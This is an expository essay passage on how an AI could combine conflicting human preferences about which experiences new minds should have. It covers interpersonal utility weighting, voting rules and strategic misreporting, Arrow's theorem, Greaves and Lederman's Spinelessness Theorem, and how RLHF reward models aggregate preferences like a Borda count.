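Greaves's reply works only if well-being has no independent scale. If Hewitt is right that goodness is a felt quality, such a scale exists, and choices between gambles could misrepresent it. Even if Greaves is right, the AI still has to choose what "how much better" means, and in the square-root example that choice determines which state billions of minds will be in.

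### Equal votes, strong feelings, power and brains

The simplest weighting gives everyone's 0-to-1 scale the same weight. Harsanyi's second argument for utilitarianism supports something like this. He asked what a rational person would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. Tomasik replies that Harsanyi assumes what he is trying to prove, because we could just as well imagine that the chance of being someone depends on the size of their brain or on how much power they have.

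Equal weights can also look absurd. Tomasik imagines a creature whose life can go only two ways, with 62 cookies or with 63. On its scale, 62 cookies score 0 and 63 score 1. Somebody else will either die after days of torture, which scores 0, or live a fulfilling life, which scores 1. With equal weights, the extra cookie matters as much as preventing the torture.

Weighting by strength of preference avoids this. Chris and Dorothy would tie over the domino towers if each counted once. If Dorothy's preference is twice as strong as Chris's, Tomasik would give it twice the weight, and the towers would not be built. The number of people still matters. If there were three people like Chris, their combined weight would be 3 against Dorothy's 2, and the towers would be built.

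The difficulty is measuring the strength. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, thinks people do this all the time, for instance when they have a spare concert ticket and wonder which friend would enjoy it most. He believes sceptics have greatly exaggerated the problem for ordinary pleasures and misfortunes. But when a group of people claim to greatly enjoy a very esoteric kind of abstract art that he doesn't enjoy, he admits he may have no way of telling whether they really do or are deceiving themselves. Fortunately, he adds, few moral or political decisions depend on such cases. The choice between ecstasy and absorbed work does seem to depend on one, at least for anyone who has known only one of the two.

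Weighting by power is easier to carry out. Economists often measure preferences by what people will pay, which gives the rich more influence, and negotiators get whatever their bargaining position allows. Tomasik sees some appeal in this, since power is a fact about the world rather than an opinion about what is fair. He rejects it because animals and future generations would count only if someone powerful cared about them. It fits especially badly here because the new minds don't exist yet and so have no power, while the AI or whoever controls it may have nearly all of it.

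A fourth possibility is to weight minds by their capacity for experience. Tomasik worries that if every organism counted the same, plants and bacteria might dominate the total because there are so many of them. He would give even a thermostat an extremely tiny weight, but would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. He is unsure how strongly the weights should depend on brains. Nine human beings would presumably have almost equal weights, so this approach matters mainly when an AI compares people with animals or with minds unlike ours.

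### Monsters, copies and infinite preferences

Each weighting handles some cases badly. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a *utility monster*, a being that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If we want the greatest total utility, it seems we should give the monster everything.

Suppose one of the two people who prefer contentment feels everything m times as strongly as the others do. Weighted by strength, the totals are 4 for ecstasy, 3.45 + 0.45m for absorbed work and 2 + m for contentment. If m is 1,000, these come to 4, 453 and 1,002, and the other eight people have no influence. But contentment wins whenever m is above about 2.6, so a much smaller difference in strength can also decide a close case.

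A defender of strength weighting can say that this is the right result. Most people accept that one person's kidney stone outweighs several people's itches, and perhaps we object to the monster only because we can't imagine feelings a thousand times as strong as ours. This reply is reasonable if the monster already exists, but less reassuring if an AI could build one or people could turn themselves into monsters to give their views more weight.

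Equal weights give the monster one vote like anyone else. Capacity weights still let it dominate if its brain really can feel that much more, and power weights let whoever has the most power dominate. But equal weights are vulnerable to copying. Suppose the AI, or one of the people it consults, can duplicate minds. With n people who prefer contentment, the equal-range totals are 4 for ecstasy, 3 + 0.45n for absorbed work and 1 + n for contentment. Copying each contentment lover once raises n from 2 to 4, and contentment wins with 5.0, against 4.8 for absorbed work and 4.0 for ecstasy.

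If a mind is copied, every copy's suffering can count in full while the copies share the original's single vote on what other minds should be like. This seems better than counting identical minds once, however many there are. Under that rule, torturing a million identical copies would be no worse than torturing one, which is hard to believe, and the copies would stop being identical as soon as they had different experiences. An AI could also fix the list of voters before anyone has a reason to make copies, although this would exclude minds created later for good reasons. Power weights are less vulnerable to copying, since copies who have to divide the original's money have no more of it in total.

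Tomasik's own way of counting has a related problem. He would weight a preference by how many moments minds hold it, so one held for a billion years would matter far more than one held for a millisecond. By that measure, the wishes of the elderly might outweigh those of the young. If a digital mind ran at double speed, its preferences could presumably count twice as much as anyone else's held for the same time.

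The hardest case is a person who would not accept a single second of torture in return for eternal bliss. Ordinary utilities can't represent her preferences, because von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that some gamble between bliss and torture is exactly as good for her as contentment. She prefers contentment to any such gamble, however small the chance of torture.

Suppose we approximate her preferences with a very large number, putting bliss at 1, contentment at 0 and torture at −1,000,000. A one-in-a-million chance of torture then matters as much to her as the difference between bliss and contentment. If we weight people by the strength of their preferences and make the number large enough, her preferences outweigh everyone else's. If we instead rescale her preferences to run from 0 to 1, torture is at 0, contentment at about 0.999999 and bliss at 1. She then has almost no influence over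 the choice between contentment and bliss, because the gap between torture and contentment takes up nearly the whole scale.

*Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) proves a version of Harsanyi's theorem without the assumption she violates. Utilities can then be arrays of numbers instead of single numbers, which makes it possible to represent her preferences. But she could still dominate the ranking. If the AI compared the entries for torture first, her entry could decide the ranking before the AI considered anything else.

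Tomasik would treat her preference as extremely strong but finite. Ordinary behaviour supports this view. People who drive to a party accept a tiny chance of an agonising accident, so either they aren't thinking about the risk or their aversion isn't infinite. But he also sees some reason to give extra weight to preventing suffering, because few people have the opposite preference and would accept endless headaches and nausea for one second of bliss. (He describes himself as a negative utilitarian, so he was already inclined to give it extra weight.) He also points out that people who would accept a second of torture in return for eternal bliss might change their minds during the torture, which an AI would miss if it consulted nine comfortable people.

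### Voting

If people can't agree on how to compare utilities, the AI could use only the order in which each person ranks the states. The four people in the first group rank them E, C, A. The next three rank them A, C, E, and the last two rank them C, A, E.

Counting first choices gives ecstasy 4, absorbed work 3 and contentment 2. A *runoff* eliminates contentment because it has the fewest first choices. Its two supporters move to absorbed work, which then beats ecstasy 5–4. In Condorcet's pairwise votes, contentment beats ecstasy 5–4 and absorbed work 6–3, and absorbed work beats ecstasy 5–4. Borda's method gives each state two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. The table compares these results with the totals of normalised utilities.

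| Procedure | E | A | C | Winner | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 4 | 3 | 2 | E | Being the favourite of many people |
| Runoff | 4 | 5 | out | A | Having enough first choices to stay in, then beating one rival |
| Pairwise contests won | 0 | 1 | 2 | C | Majority support against each rival |
| Borda count | 8 | 8 | 11 | C | High average position |
| Equal-range total | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 | E | Large gains compared with each person's range |
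| Equal-variance total | 0.49 | 0.74 | −1.23 | A | Large gains compared with the spread of each person's utilities |

Ecstasy does well on first choices even though five of the nine people rank it last. Only two people put contentment first, but nobody puts it last.

Contentment wins the Borda count but comes last in both totals because Borda treats every second place as halfway between first and third. Replacing each middle utility in the running case (0.1, 0.2 and 0.45) with 0.5 gives equal-range totals of 4 for ecstasy, 4 for absorbed work and 5.5 for contentment, which are half the Borda scores. But for seven of the nine people, contentment is much closer to the worst state than to the best.

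So if the gambles measure how strongly people feel, Borda ignores information that should have changed the result. If they partly measure how much people like risk, ignoring them matters less. In the example with square roots, contentment came first in the totals as well.

### Lying about preferences

Voting rules also differ in how easily people can exploit them. Suppose the AI announces that it will use equal-range totals. One of the two people who prefer contentment sees that ecstasy, the state he ranks last, is about to beat absorbed work by 4.0 to 3.9. He reports a utility of 1 for absorbed work instead of his true 0.45, which raises its total to 4.45 and makes it win. He gets an outcome worth 0.45 to him instead of 0. Any report above 0.55 would have been enough.

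The people who love ecstasy can lie too. They can't raise ecstasy any further, because it is already at 1, but they slightly prefer contentment to absorbed work. If two of them report 1 for contentment instead of 0.1, its total rises from 3.0 to 4.8 and it beats absorbed work. The person who started the lying gets his favourite state, but the AI can learn very little about anyone from the totals.

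Under the Borda count, none of the three groups could get a better result in this case by misreporting its ranking, but that is luck. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved what is now called the *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*. It applies to any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, if at least three options can win and people may rank them in any order. Under such a rule, either the same person always gets the result they like best, or somebody can sometimes get a better result by lying. Gibbard's version also covers rules that use scores, such as equal range.

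One solution is *random dictatorship*, discussed in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026). The AI picks one person at random and does what that person wants. Lying can't help, because your report matters only if the AI picks you, and then you want it to be accurate. With the nine people, ecstasy would have a 4/9 chance of winning, absorbed work 3/9 and contentment 2/9. The drawback is that the AI never looks for a compromise. Contentment has the smallest chance, even though it beats each of the other two in a majority vote, and the expected equal-range total is 3.74, compared with 4.0 for choosing ecstasy.

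A superintelligence that reads brains would see that the man's utility for absorbed work is 0.45, whatever he says. But if he can change his own preferences, through training, drugs or surgery, he can raise it to 1 before the AI scans him. His enthusiasm for absorbed work will then be sincere, and ecstasy will lose just as it did when he lied.

Changing his preferences is harder than lying about them, and he has to live with the result, though he may be able to change back afterwards. The AI could also detect the trick by reading his reasons, or avoid it by using the preferences he had before he heard about the decision. But people change their preferences for good reasons as well. If he took up chess to influence the vote and came to love it, it's unclear whether the old preference or the new one should count. A brain scan can show the history of a preference, but the AI still needs a rule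 for which histories to accept. A group that expected strong feelings to carry extra weight would also have a reason to raise its children to be fanatics.

### How AI training combines preferences today

Developers of language models already combine the preferences of people who disagree, often without deliberately choosing a rule. In the standard method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people see two answers to a question and say which they prefer. The developers use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores answers. They then train the language model to produce answers that score highly.

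The usual formula for the scores, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer y to answer z depends on the gap between their scores, r(y) and r(z):

chance = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives 73%. The formula treats disagreement as random noise around one shared opinion. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that when people really do disagree, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores under ideal conditions.

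Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the comparisons as closely as possible. At the best fit, the predicted chance that an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative equals the share of comparisons in which people prefer it. A higher score always means a higher predicted chance, so answers that win a larger share of comparisons get higher scores. That share is the answer's Borda score, apart from a change of scale, so the trained scores rank answers in the same order as their Borda scores.

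We can work this out for the nine people by treating the three states as answers to "How should the new minds feel?" Contentment wins 11 of its 18 comparisons, and ecstasy and absorbed work each win 8 of 18. If we set the scores of ecstasy and absorbed work to 0, the best-fitting score for contentment is ln(11/7) = 0.45. The reward model then predicts that 61% of people prefer contentment to either alternative. The actual figures are 56% against ecstasy and 67% against absorbed work.

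The last stage of training can turn this small lead into near certainty. In the ideal case, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the language model starts by giving all three answers equally often, it ends up recommending contentment 44% of the time when β is 1 and 98% when β is 10, even though seven of the nine people would have put something else first.

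The result about Borda scores assumes that the developers know how the whole population would judge every pair of answers, and that each answer can have any score. Real reward models are trained on a small sample of comparisons and calculate all their scores from the same set of learned numbers, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that such a model can rank two answers the wrong way round even if everyone agrees about them, which the Borda count never does. Many developers replace each set of judgements with the majority's verdict before training. In the ideal case, this ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. Among the nine people, contentment still comes first, but absorbed work now beats ecstasy instead of tying with it.

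Whichever of these rules the training follows, it misses how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each person makes one comparison, a population that doesn't care either way can look the same as one split evenly between two passionate camps. In the running case, the reward model would score contentment higher, even though its equal-range total is only three quarters of ecstasy's. The worst possible loss grows as people become more consistent in choosing the answer they prefer, because inconsistent choices give information about the strength of a preference. Someone who barely prefers one answer will sometimes pick the other, while someone who strongly prefers it hardly ever will.

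An alternative, *Nash learning from human feedback*, doesn't use scores. It looks for a way of answering that people prefer to any other at least half the time, on average. If one answer beats every other in majority votes, as contentment does here, the method always gives that answer. If majority preferences form a circle, it chooses among the answers at random. In the earlier example of a circle, with three equal groups, it would choose each state a third of the time. Halpern and colleagues report that when each person makes only one comparison, no rule guarantees a smaller worst-case loss than this one as people's choices become more consistent.

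Asking for more information may help more than changing the rule. Under some conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what kinds of preferences exist in the population and how common each is. Developers could then use any rule they liked. How long people take to answer can also indicate how strongly they feel.

Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest estimating each person's preferences separately and openly choosing a rule for combining them. One of their proposals is to maximise total utility while limiting how badly any person or group can do. Suppose the AI can choose a state by lottery and must give everyone an expected utility of at least 0.3 on the equal-range scale. The best lottery then gives ecstasy a 1/3 chance and absorbed work a 2/3 chance. The four people who love ecstasy expect 0.33, the three who love absorbed work expect 0.67, and the last two expect 0.45 ×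 2/3 = 0.3. The total is 3.93, less than 2% below the 4.0 from choosing ecstasy outright, which would give five people a utility of 0.

Limiting harm lowers the total only slightly here because ecstasy and absorbed work had almost the same total to begin with. In other cases, it will sometimes lower the total more. Wojtowicz and colleagues apply their rules to people's actual preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, chatbot answers and trolley problems (dilemmas about whom to save in an accident). Their method assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, which is more plausible for kidney allocation than for ecstasy. They cite Harsanyi's theorem as their reason for adding people's utilities, so whoever uses the method still has to choose how much weight each person's utility gets.

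## Deciding which conditions on the ranking to give up

Each procedure in the previous section has a feature that looks like a flaw. Counting first choices ignores the rest of each person's ranking, for instance, and pairwise votes can form a circle. An AI could list everything a good rule should do and then look for a rule that does all of it, instead of trying procedures one at a time. Kenneth Arrow took this approach as a graduate student around 1950. He proved that no rule can meet every condition on even a short, modest-looking list.

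### Arrow's theorem

Let x Rᵢ y mean that person i likes x at least as much as y, and x Pᵢ y mean that person i prefers x to y. A *profile* lists everyone's rankings. The aggregation rule turns each profile into a collective ranking, where x R y means that x is at least as good as y and x P y means that x is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions.

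1. *Unrestricted domain*: the rule gives a result for every profile (R₁, …, Rₙ). There are 13 ways to rank three states if ties are possible, so nine people can produce 13⁹ profiles, or about 10.6 billion. The rule has to handle all of them, including those in which everybody ranks ecstasy last.
2. *Social ordering*: the result compares every pair, and if x R y and y R z, then x R z. If ecstasy is at least as good as contentment, and contentment is at least as good as absorbed work, then ecstasy is at least as good as absorbed work.
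3. *Weak Pareto*: if x Pᵢ y for every person i, then x P y. If all nine people prefer contentment to agony, contentment ranks higher.
4. *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person d such that, in every profile and for every x and y, x P y whenever x P_d y. Nobody gets their way about every pair of states regardless of what the other eight think.
5. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if everybody ranks x against y the same way in two profiles, the rule also ranks x against y the same way in both. If someone changes her mind only about contentment, ecstasy and absorbed work stay in the same order.

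Arrow's theorem is that with three or more options, no rule meets all five.

Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except social ordering. Three people who rank ecstasy (E), absorbed work (A) and contentment (C) in the orders EAC, ACE and CEA produce the same circle as the three equal groups in the earlier example. An AI might try to break the circle with a knockout, in which people vote between two states and then between the winner and the third. But whoever sets the order of the votes then chooses the experience. If the first vote is between ecstasy and absorbed work, ecstasy wins but then loses to contentment. If it is between absorbed work and contentment, absorbed work wins but then loses to ecstasy. If it is between contentment and ecstasy, contentment wins but then loses to absorbed work.

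Some of Arrow's conditions are stricter than an AI needs. It could leave some states unranked, and it might never encounter some of the stranger combinations of preferences. It also knows people's utilities, while Arrow's framework uses only their rankings. *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) shows that relaxing the conditions in all of these ways still leaves a serious problem.

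### Ranking only what nobody disputes

Greaves and Lederman ask how to combine people's extended preferences when those preferences differ. Their mathematics doesn't depend on what people are ranking, so it also applies to the nine people's views about the new minds.

They start with a rule that Matthew Adler has recommended, the *Strong Pareto Rule*:

x R y if and only if x Rᵢ y for every person i

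One possible condition is that a state is at least as good as another only if nobody prefers the other. This seemingly safe minimum ranks nothing in the running case, because people disagree about every pair. If we add agony to the list, all three states rank above it, but the AI learns only that it shouldn't fill the world with agony.

Consulting more people makes unanimity less likely. Suppose each person independently has a 99% chance of preferring one state to another. The chance that 100 people all have that preference is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For 1,000 people it is about 1 in 23,000.

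An AI might also count the preferences of possible minds, since it could build minds with almost any tastes. But if a preference for ecstasy over contentment is rationally permissible, the reverse presumably is too. If the rule counts every permissible preference, it can't rank any two states about which people could reasonably disagree.

The trouble with this rule is that anyone who prefers x to y can veto ranking y above x, however many people prefer y. Greaves and Lederman call such a rule "Spineless".

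### Why separate utility scales don't help

A rule that used utilities might avoid the problem, because utilities contain more information than rankings. Greaves and Lederman show that it would not, using a lemma of Amartya Sen's that has two conditions.

*Cardinal non-comparability* means that the collective ranking stays the same if we replace each person's utilities uᵢ with aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, where aᵢ is positive and can differ from person to person. This is reasonable if the zero and unit of each person's utility scale are arbitrary. The other condition, a version of independence, is that the collective ranking of x and y depends only on people's utilities for x and y. Sen proved that a rule meeting both conditions can use only the order in which each person ranks the options.

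The running case shows why. One of the two people who prefer contentment has utilities of 0 for ecstasy and 0.45 for absorbed work. Suppose they were 0 and 45 instead. We can get from one pair to the other by multiplying all his utilities by 100, which makes no difference to the ranking. The multiplication also moves contentment from 1 to 100, but by independence contentment can't affect how ecstasy compares with absorbed work. The rule must therefore treat 0.45 and 45 alike. In general, we can turn his utilities u for x and y into any other pair u′ with the same order by using

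a = (u′(x) − u′(y)) / (u(x) − u(y))

and choosing b to match. (If he is indifferent between x and y, changing b is enough.)

So 0.45 measures the strength of his preference only relative to something else, which in the equal-range totals is contentment, at 1. If we take contentment off the list, absorbed work becomes his best option and rises from 0.45 to 1. Absorbed work then beats ecstasy by 5 to 4, whereas it loses by 3.9 to 4.0 when contentment is on the list.

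The lemma doesn't apply if the AI has a real common unit for measuring different people's gains. If it could match people's brain states well enough to compare their gains, it could add the utilities and keep independence, because a third state wouldn't change anyone's measured gain from having one of the first two rather than the other.

Shared grades would also avoid the problem. If people grade each state as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible, the AI can rank states by their median grades. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this method meets all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Suppose the five people who rank ecstasy last all call it poor and the other four call it excellent. Its median grade is poor, whether or not agony is on the list. But everyone has to mean the same thing by "poor". If their thresholds for a grade can differ widely,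 an impossibility theorem closely related to Arrow's applies. Grades therefore need the kind of comparison between people that supertasters make difficult.

### The Spinelessness Theorem

Greaves and Lederman then prove that, without such comparisons, many other rules have the same defect as the Strong Pareto Rule. Their conditions are as follows.

- *Reflexivity*: x R x, so every state is at least as good as itself.
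- *Weak Pareto*, as in Arrow's theorem.
- *Quasi-transitivity*: if x P y and y P z, then x P z. This covers only "better", and "equally good" needn't carry over.
- *Independence*, as in Arrow's theorem.
- *Sufficient diversity*: for any four states in some set Z, people could hold any combination of rankings of those four. They needn't be able to hold every ranking of everything.
- *Anonymity*: the rule doesn't favour anybody because of who they are.

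The theorem is that everybody then has a veto over every pair of states in Z.

The rule no longer has to compare every pair. Anonymity is the only condition stronger than Arrow's, and it needs careful wording when people are ranking lives. Annie's views about her own possible lives can count for more than Ben's views about them, as long as Ben's views count for more about his own. None of the nine people is one of the new minds, so here their views can count equally.

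The proof is about *decisive* groups. A group is decisive over a pair of experiences, x and y, if x ranks above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y.

Suppose a group can get ecstasy ranked above absorbed work even when everyone else prefers absorbed work. Suppose also that its members rank ecstasy first, absorbed work second and contentment third, while everyone else puts absorbed work first. Ecstasy then ranks above absorbed work because the group prefers it, and absorbed work ranks above contentment because everybody prefers it. By quasi-transitivity, ecstasy ranks above contentment. We haven't said how the people outside the group rank ecstasy against contentment, so by independence their views on that pair don't matter. The group is therefore decisive over ecstasy and contentment too, and similar steps extend its power to every pair.

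A similar argument shows that if two groups are decisive, the group of people who belong to both is also decisive. Weak Pareto implies that everyone together is decisive, so there must be one smallest decisive group, which is contained in all the others.

Each of its members has a veto. Suppose one of them, Ana, preferred x to y and the rule still ranked y above x. By the same reasoning as before, the people who didn't share her preference could then get their way about y and some third state, which would make them a decisive group. But every decisive group contains Ana, so the rule can't rank y above x when she prefers x.

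Anonymity completes the proof. If the smallest decisive group left Ben out, we could swap him with a member, and the new group would also have to be the smallest decisive group. There is only one such group, so it must include everybody.

Without anonymity, the group with the vetoes could be smaller. Allan Gibbard had already found that if "better" has to be transitive but "equally good" does not, Arrow's other conditions lead to rule by such a group, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a "liberum veto oligarchy" and which is a dictatorship if it has only one member.

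### Three ways to avoid the vetoes

Greaves and Lederman consider giving up sufficient diversity, quasi-transitivity or independence.

Restricting the preferences that people can have sometimes works very well. In the running case nobody ranks contentment last, so we can put the states in a line from absorbed work through contentment to ecstasy, and each person likes states less the further they are from their favourite in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that an odd number of people with such *single-peaked* preferences never produce a majority circle, and that the winner is the favourite of the middle person when people are lined up by their favourites. Three of the nine people like absorbed work best, two like contentment best and four like ecstasy best, so the fifth person's favourite is contentment, which wins.

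But people's preferences about experiences may not fit on one line. In the majority circle, each state comes last for somebody, so none of them can go in the middle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that discussion sometimes brings people closer to a shared line. An AI could encourage such discussion, but it can't count on people agreeing about the line.

Greaves and Lederman argue that we can't avoid the theorem by considering only the preferences people actually have, because there is still a question about what would be better if those preferences were different. The answers for all possible profiles together make up one rule with a broad domain, and the theorem applies to that rule. Someone could say that the answers needn't have anything to do with one another. The economist Ian Little said something like this in 1952, when he described a change of tastes as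 a new world with a new order. This amounts to giving up independence, since independence is the condition that links the answers.

Another option is to weaken quasi-transitivity and require only that the ranking contain no circles. Ecstasy could then rank above absorbed work, and absorbed work above contentment, without ecstasy ranking above contentment. The AI could still find a state that no other state beats. For example, it could rank one state above another only if at least seven of the nine people prefer it. With three states, this rule can't produce a circle. A circle would need at least 3 × 7 = 21 supporting preferences, but each consistent person can hold at most two of the three preferences in the circle, so nine people can supply at most 18.

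Greaves and Lederman find such a ranking too strange to accept. The seven-person rule also has a practical weakness, because longer lists of states allow longer circles. Requiring seven votes prevents circles among up to four states, and requiring eight prevents them among up to eight. With nine states, nine people can produce a circle in which each state beats the next by eight votes to one, so only unanimity prevents circles, and that gives everybody a veto again. The rule would therefore not be enough for an AI that could produce thousands of kinds of experience.

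That leaves independence, which Greaves and Lederman recommend giving up. Their main reason is that they know of no good argument for it in this setting. In elections, people often defend independence as a protection against strategic voting. Greaves and Lederman reply that their question is what makes a life better given people's real preferences, so lying doesn't come into it. (The reply is weaker for an AI that has announced its rule, since people can change their preferences to influence the result.)

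Arrow's own arguments give little support to his independence condition either. He pointed out that if a candidate dies after the votes are in, people's opinions of the dead candidate shouldn't affect the choice among the living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in this case the available options change and the preferences stay the same, but his condition is about what happens when preferences change. Arrow also argued that nobody can observe preferences about unavailable options, which hardly applies to an AI that can predict what anyone would choose. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objects that a third option may be relevant to the choice between two others. In the American presidential election of 2000, voters' opinions of Ralph Nader were evidence about how they compared George W. Bush with Al Gore.

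If we give up independence, we still have to choose a rule. Greaves and Lederman are unenthusiastic about the Borda count, because anyone willing to use positions in a ranking could compare people by those positions directly and wouldn't need extended preferences. They find the *Kemeny–Young rule* more promising. It chooses the collective ranking that disagrees least often with individual people's rankings of pairs of options. In the running case, that ranking is C, A, E. Three people disagree that contentment beats absorbed work, four that absorbed work beats ecstasy, and four that contentment beats ecstasy, for a total of 11 disagreements.

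The Kemeny–Young rule can also produce a ranking when majority preferences form a circle. Suppose four people rank ecstasy (E), absorbed work (A) and contentment (C) in the order E, A, C, three rank them A, C, E, and two rank them C, E, A. Majorities prefer E to A, A to C, and C to E, but the ranking E, A, C has 10 disagreements, fewer than any other. It puts ecstasy above contentment although five of the nine people prefer contentment. If absorbed work weren't on the list, contentment would win. The rule also ignores how strongly people feel, so Greaves and Lederman suggest looking for a version that uses utilities, but they don't offer one.

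### What adding agony does to the ranking

Equal range uses utilities and violates independence, so it illustrates the problems that violating independence can cause. Suppose the AI adds agony to the list, though nobody wants the AI to choose it. The four people who love ecstasy dread agony and put it at −9 on their original scale. The other five put it at −1.

The range is now 10 for each of the four people who prefer ecstasy and 2 for each of the other five. On the new scale, the four have ecstasy at 1, contentment at 0.91 and absorbed work at 0.9. The three who prefer absorbed work have it at 1, contentment at 0.6 and ecstasy at 0.5. The two who prefer contentment have it at 1, absorbed work at 0.725 and ecstasy at 0.5. The equal-range totals for the different lists are as follows.

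| States on the list | Ecstasy (E) | Absorbed work (A) | Quiet contentment (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and A | 4 | 5 | not listed |
| E, A and C | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| E, A, C and agony | 6.5 | 8.05 | 7.44 |

Absorbed work ranks above ecstasy, then below it, then above it again, although nobody has changed their view of either state. Ecstasy falls from first place to last among the original three.

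Strictly speaking, Arrow's condition is about people changing their minds, not about adding new options to the list, but equal range fails in both cases. If agony had been on the list from the start, and everyone at first thought it as bad as their worst original state, ecstasy would win by 4.0 to 3.9. If people then came to dread agony as much as they do in the last row of the table, absorbed work would win.

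A defender of equal range can say that agony is relevant, because we can use it to measure how much the choice between ecstasy and absorbed work matters to the four. They are indifferent between absorbed work for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of ecstasy and a 10% chance of agony, so ecstasy and absorbed work are only a tenth of their range apart.

This defence works only if everyone's range is equally large. The four might care about ecstasy as much as ever and dread agony far more than other people do. Equal range rules that out, so the more they fear agony, the less say they have about ecstasy. Anyone who wanted absorbed work to win would have a reason to argue for including agony, even if they were sure the AI would never choose agony.

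### Near-duplicate experiences

A new option can change the result even if it isn't extreme, for example if it is nearly the same as an existing one. Two options are *clones* if everybody ranks them next to each other. In 1987 Nicolaus Tideman proposed that removing one clone shouldn't affect whether the winner comes from the pair or from outside it.

By this definition, absorbed work and contentment are clones in the running case, because nobody ranks ecstasy between them. Counting first choices fails Tideman's condition. The five people who rank ecstasy last split their votes 3–2 between the clones, so ecstasy wins with four. If either clone is removed, the other beats ecstasy 5–4. The runoff meets the condition, and absorbed work wins the runoff whether or not contentment is an option.

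Large groups rarely have exact clones, which are options that every voter ranks side by side. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) measures how close two options are to being clones, for example by the share of voters who don't rank them side by side. With four or more options, removing one of two near-clones can change the outcome under every well-known rule that handles exact clones, however small that share is, unless it is zero. The rules did better on data from Scottish local elections, figure-skating scores and group deliberations. The closer two candidates were to being clones, the less likely it was that removing one would change the outcome.

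The Borda count is especially sensitive to added options. Suppose the AI adds a second kind of ecstasy that flickers slightly, and everybody ranks it just below the original. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, ecstasy gets 17 points, contentment 16, absorbed work 13 and flickering ecstasy 8. Ecstasy now wins, though contentment beat it 11–8 before the addition. Ecstasy gains a point from everybody, while contentment gains one only from the five people who prefer it to ecstasy.

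Formulas that use utilities can have the same problem. In the equal-variance totals, absorbed work beat ecstasy by 0.74 to 0.49. If we list absorbed work twice, with the same utilities, it loses by 0.21 to 0.59. Equal range doesn't have this problem, because a duplicate doesn't change the utilities of anyone's best and worst options.

This matters for training language models today, because under ideal conditions the reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce the same answer in many wordings, so how often an answer appears depends partly on how the developers sampled it. In the running example, ecstasy and absorbed work tie, with 8 wins each out of 18 comparisons. If we add a second version of contentment that people can't tell from the first, ecstasy wins 12 of 27 comparisons and absorbed work wins 11. If we instead add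 a second version of ecstasy, absorbed work wins 13 and ecstasy wins 12.5.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that the standard method is not robust to near-duplicates. A method is robust in this sense if adding an answer close enough to an existing one changes the existing scores as little as we like and gives the two answers almost the same score.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested the method on descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and played three types of reader, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With the original data, the reward model gave descriptions about romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-duplicates, descriptions about art scored highest on average. The researchers say that the test doesn't show how common the problem is.

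Procaccia and colleagues solve this by giving similar answers less weight. They place every answer in a space where similar answers are close together, and weight each one by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other answer. For example, three answers at the corners (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1) of a square get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a near-duplicate of (1,1) at (0.9,1), the duplicate gets 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025. Their combined weight is 0.42, not much more than the original had alone, and the other two weights hardly change. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this method is robust, and in the Paris test the average scores stayed roughly the same.

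The method requires a set of all possible answers and a measure of how similar they are, and it isn't obvious what either would be for experiences. Two brain states could be physically very similar even though only one is painful. The ranking also depends on the size of the regions. In the running case, the weighted method scores absorbed work above ecstasy if contentment has less than a third of the total weight, and below it if contentment has more. It is hard to see why the number of possible ways to be contented should decide whether ecstasy is better than absorbed work.

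### Which experiences belong on the list

An AI that gives up independence has to decide which experiences to include when it compares any two. The simplest choice is to include only the experiences it could produce. Greaves and Lederman object that if the only decision is about ice cream, equal range then treats everyone as caring equally about ice cream. A superintelligence would also keep adding to the list as it invented new experiences. Each addition could change the order of the old ones, and the AI might already have created billions of minds based on the earlier order.

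It could try to include every possible experience instead. Equal range then works only if each person's utilities have an upper and a lower limit. Even if they do, the result can depend on the extremes of the scale. In the running case, suppose the list includes worse and worse kinds of agony, while everybody's favourite stays the same and the other five people have equal ranges. Absorbed work beats ecstasy if the range of each of the four is more than 4 / 3.9 = 1.026 times that of each of the others. A 3% difference in how much people dread the worst possible experience would be enough, and nobody consulted has had it. Greaves and Lederman also doubt that "possible" has precise enough boundaries. The list could stop at what a human brain can feel or extend to anything that any physical system could feel, and the choice might change the nine people's ranges.

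A fixed reference list is more practical. The AI could choose a few dozen experiences that most people know well, from toothache to falling in love, and use them to set everyone's scale before anyone knows what the decision will be. New inventions wouldn't change the scale, and nobody could add agony to the list to influence the result. The choice of list would still be somewhat arbitrary, because a different list could change which experience ranks first.

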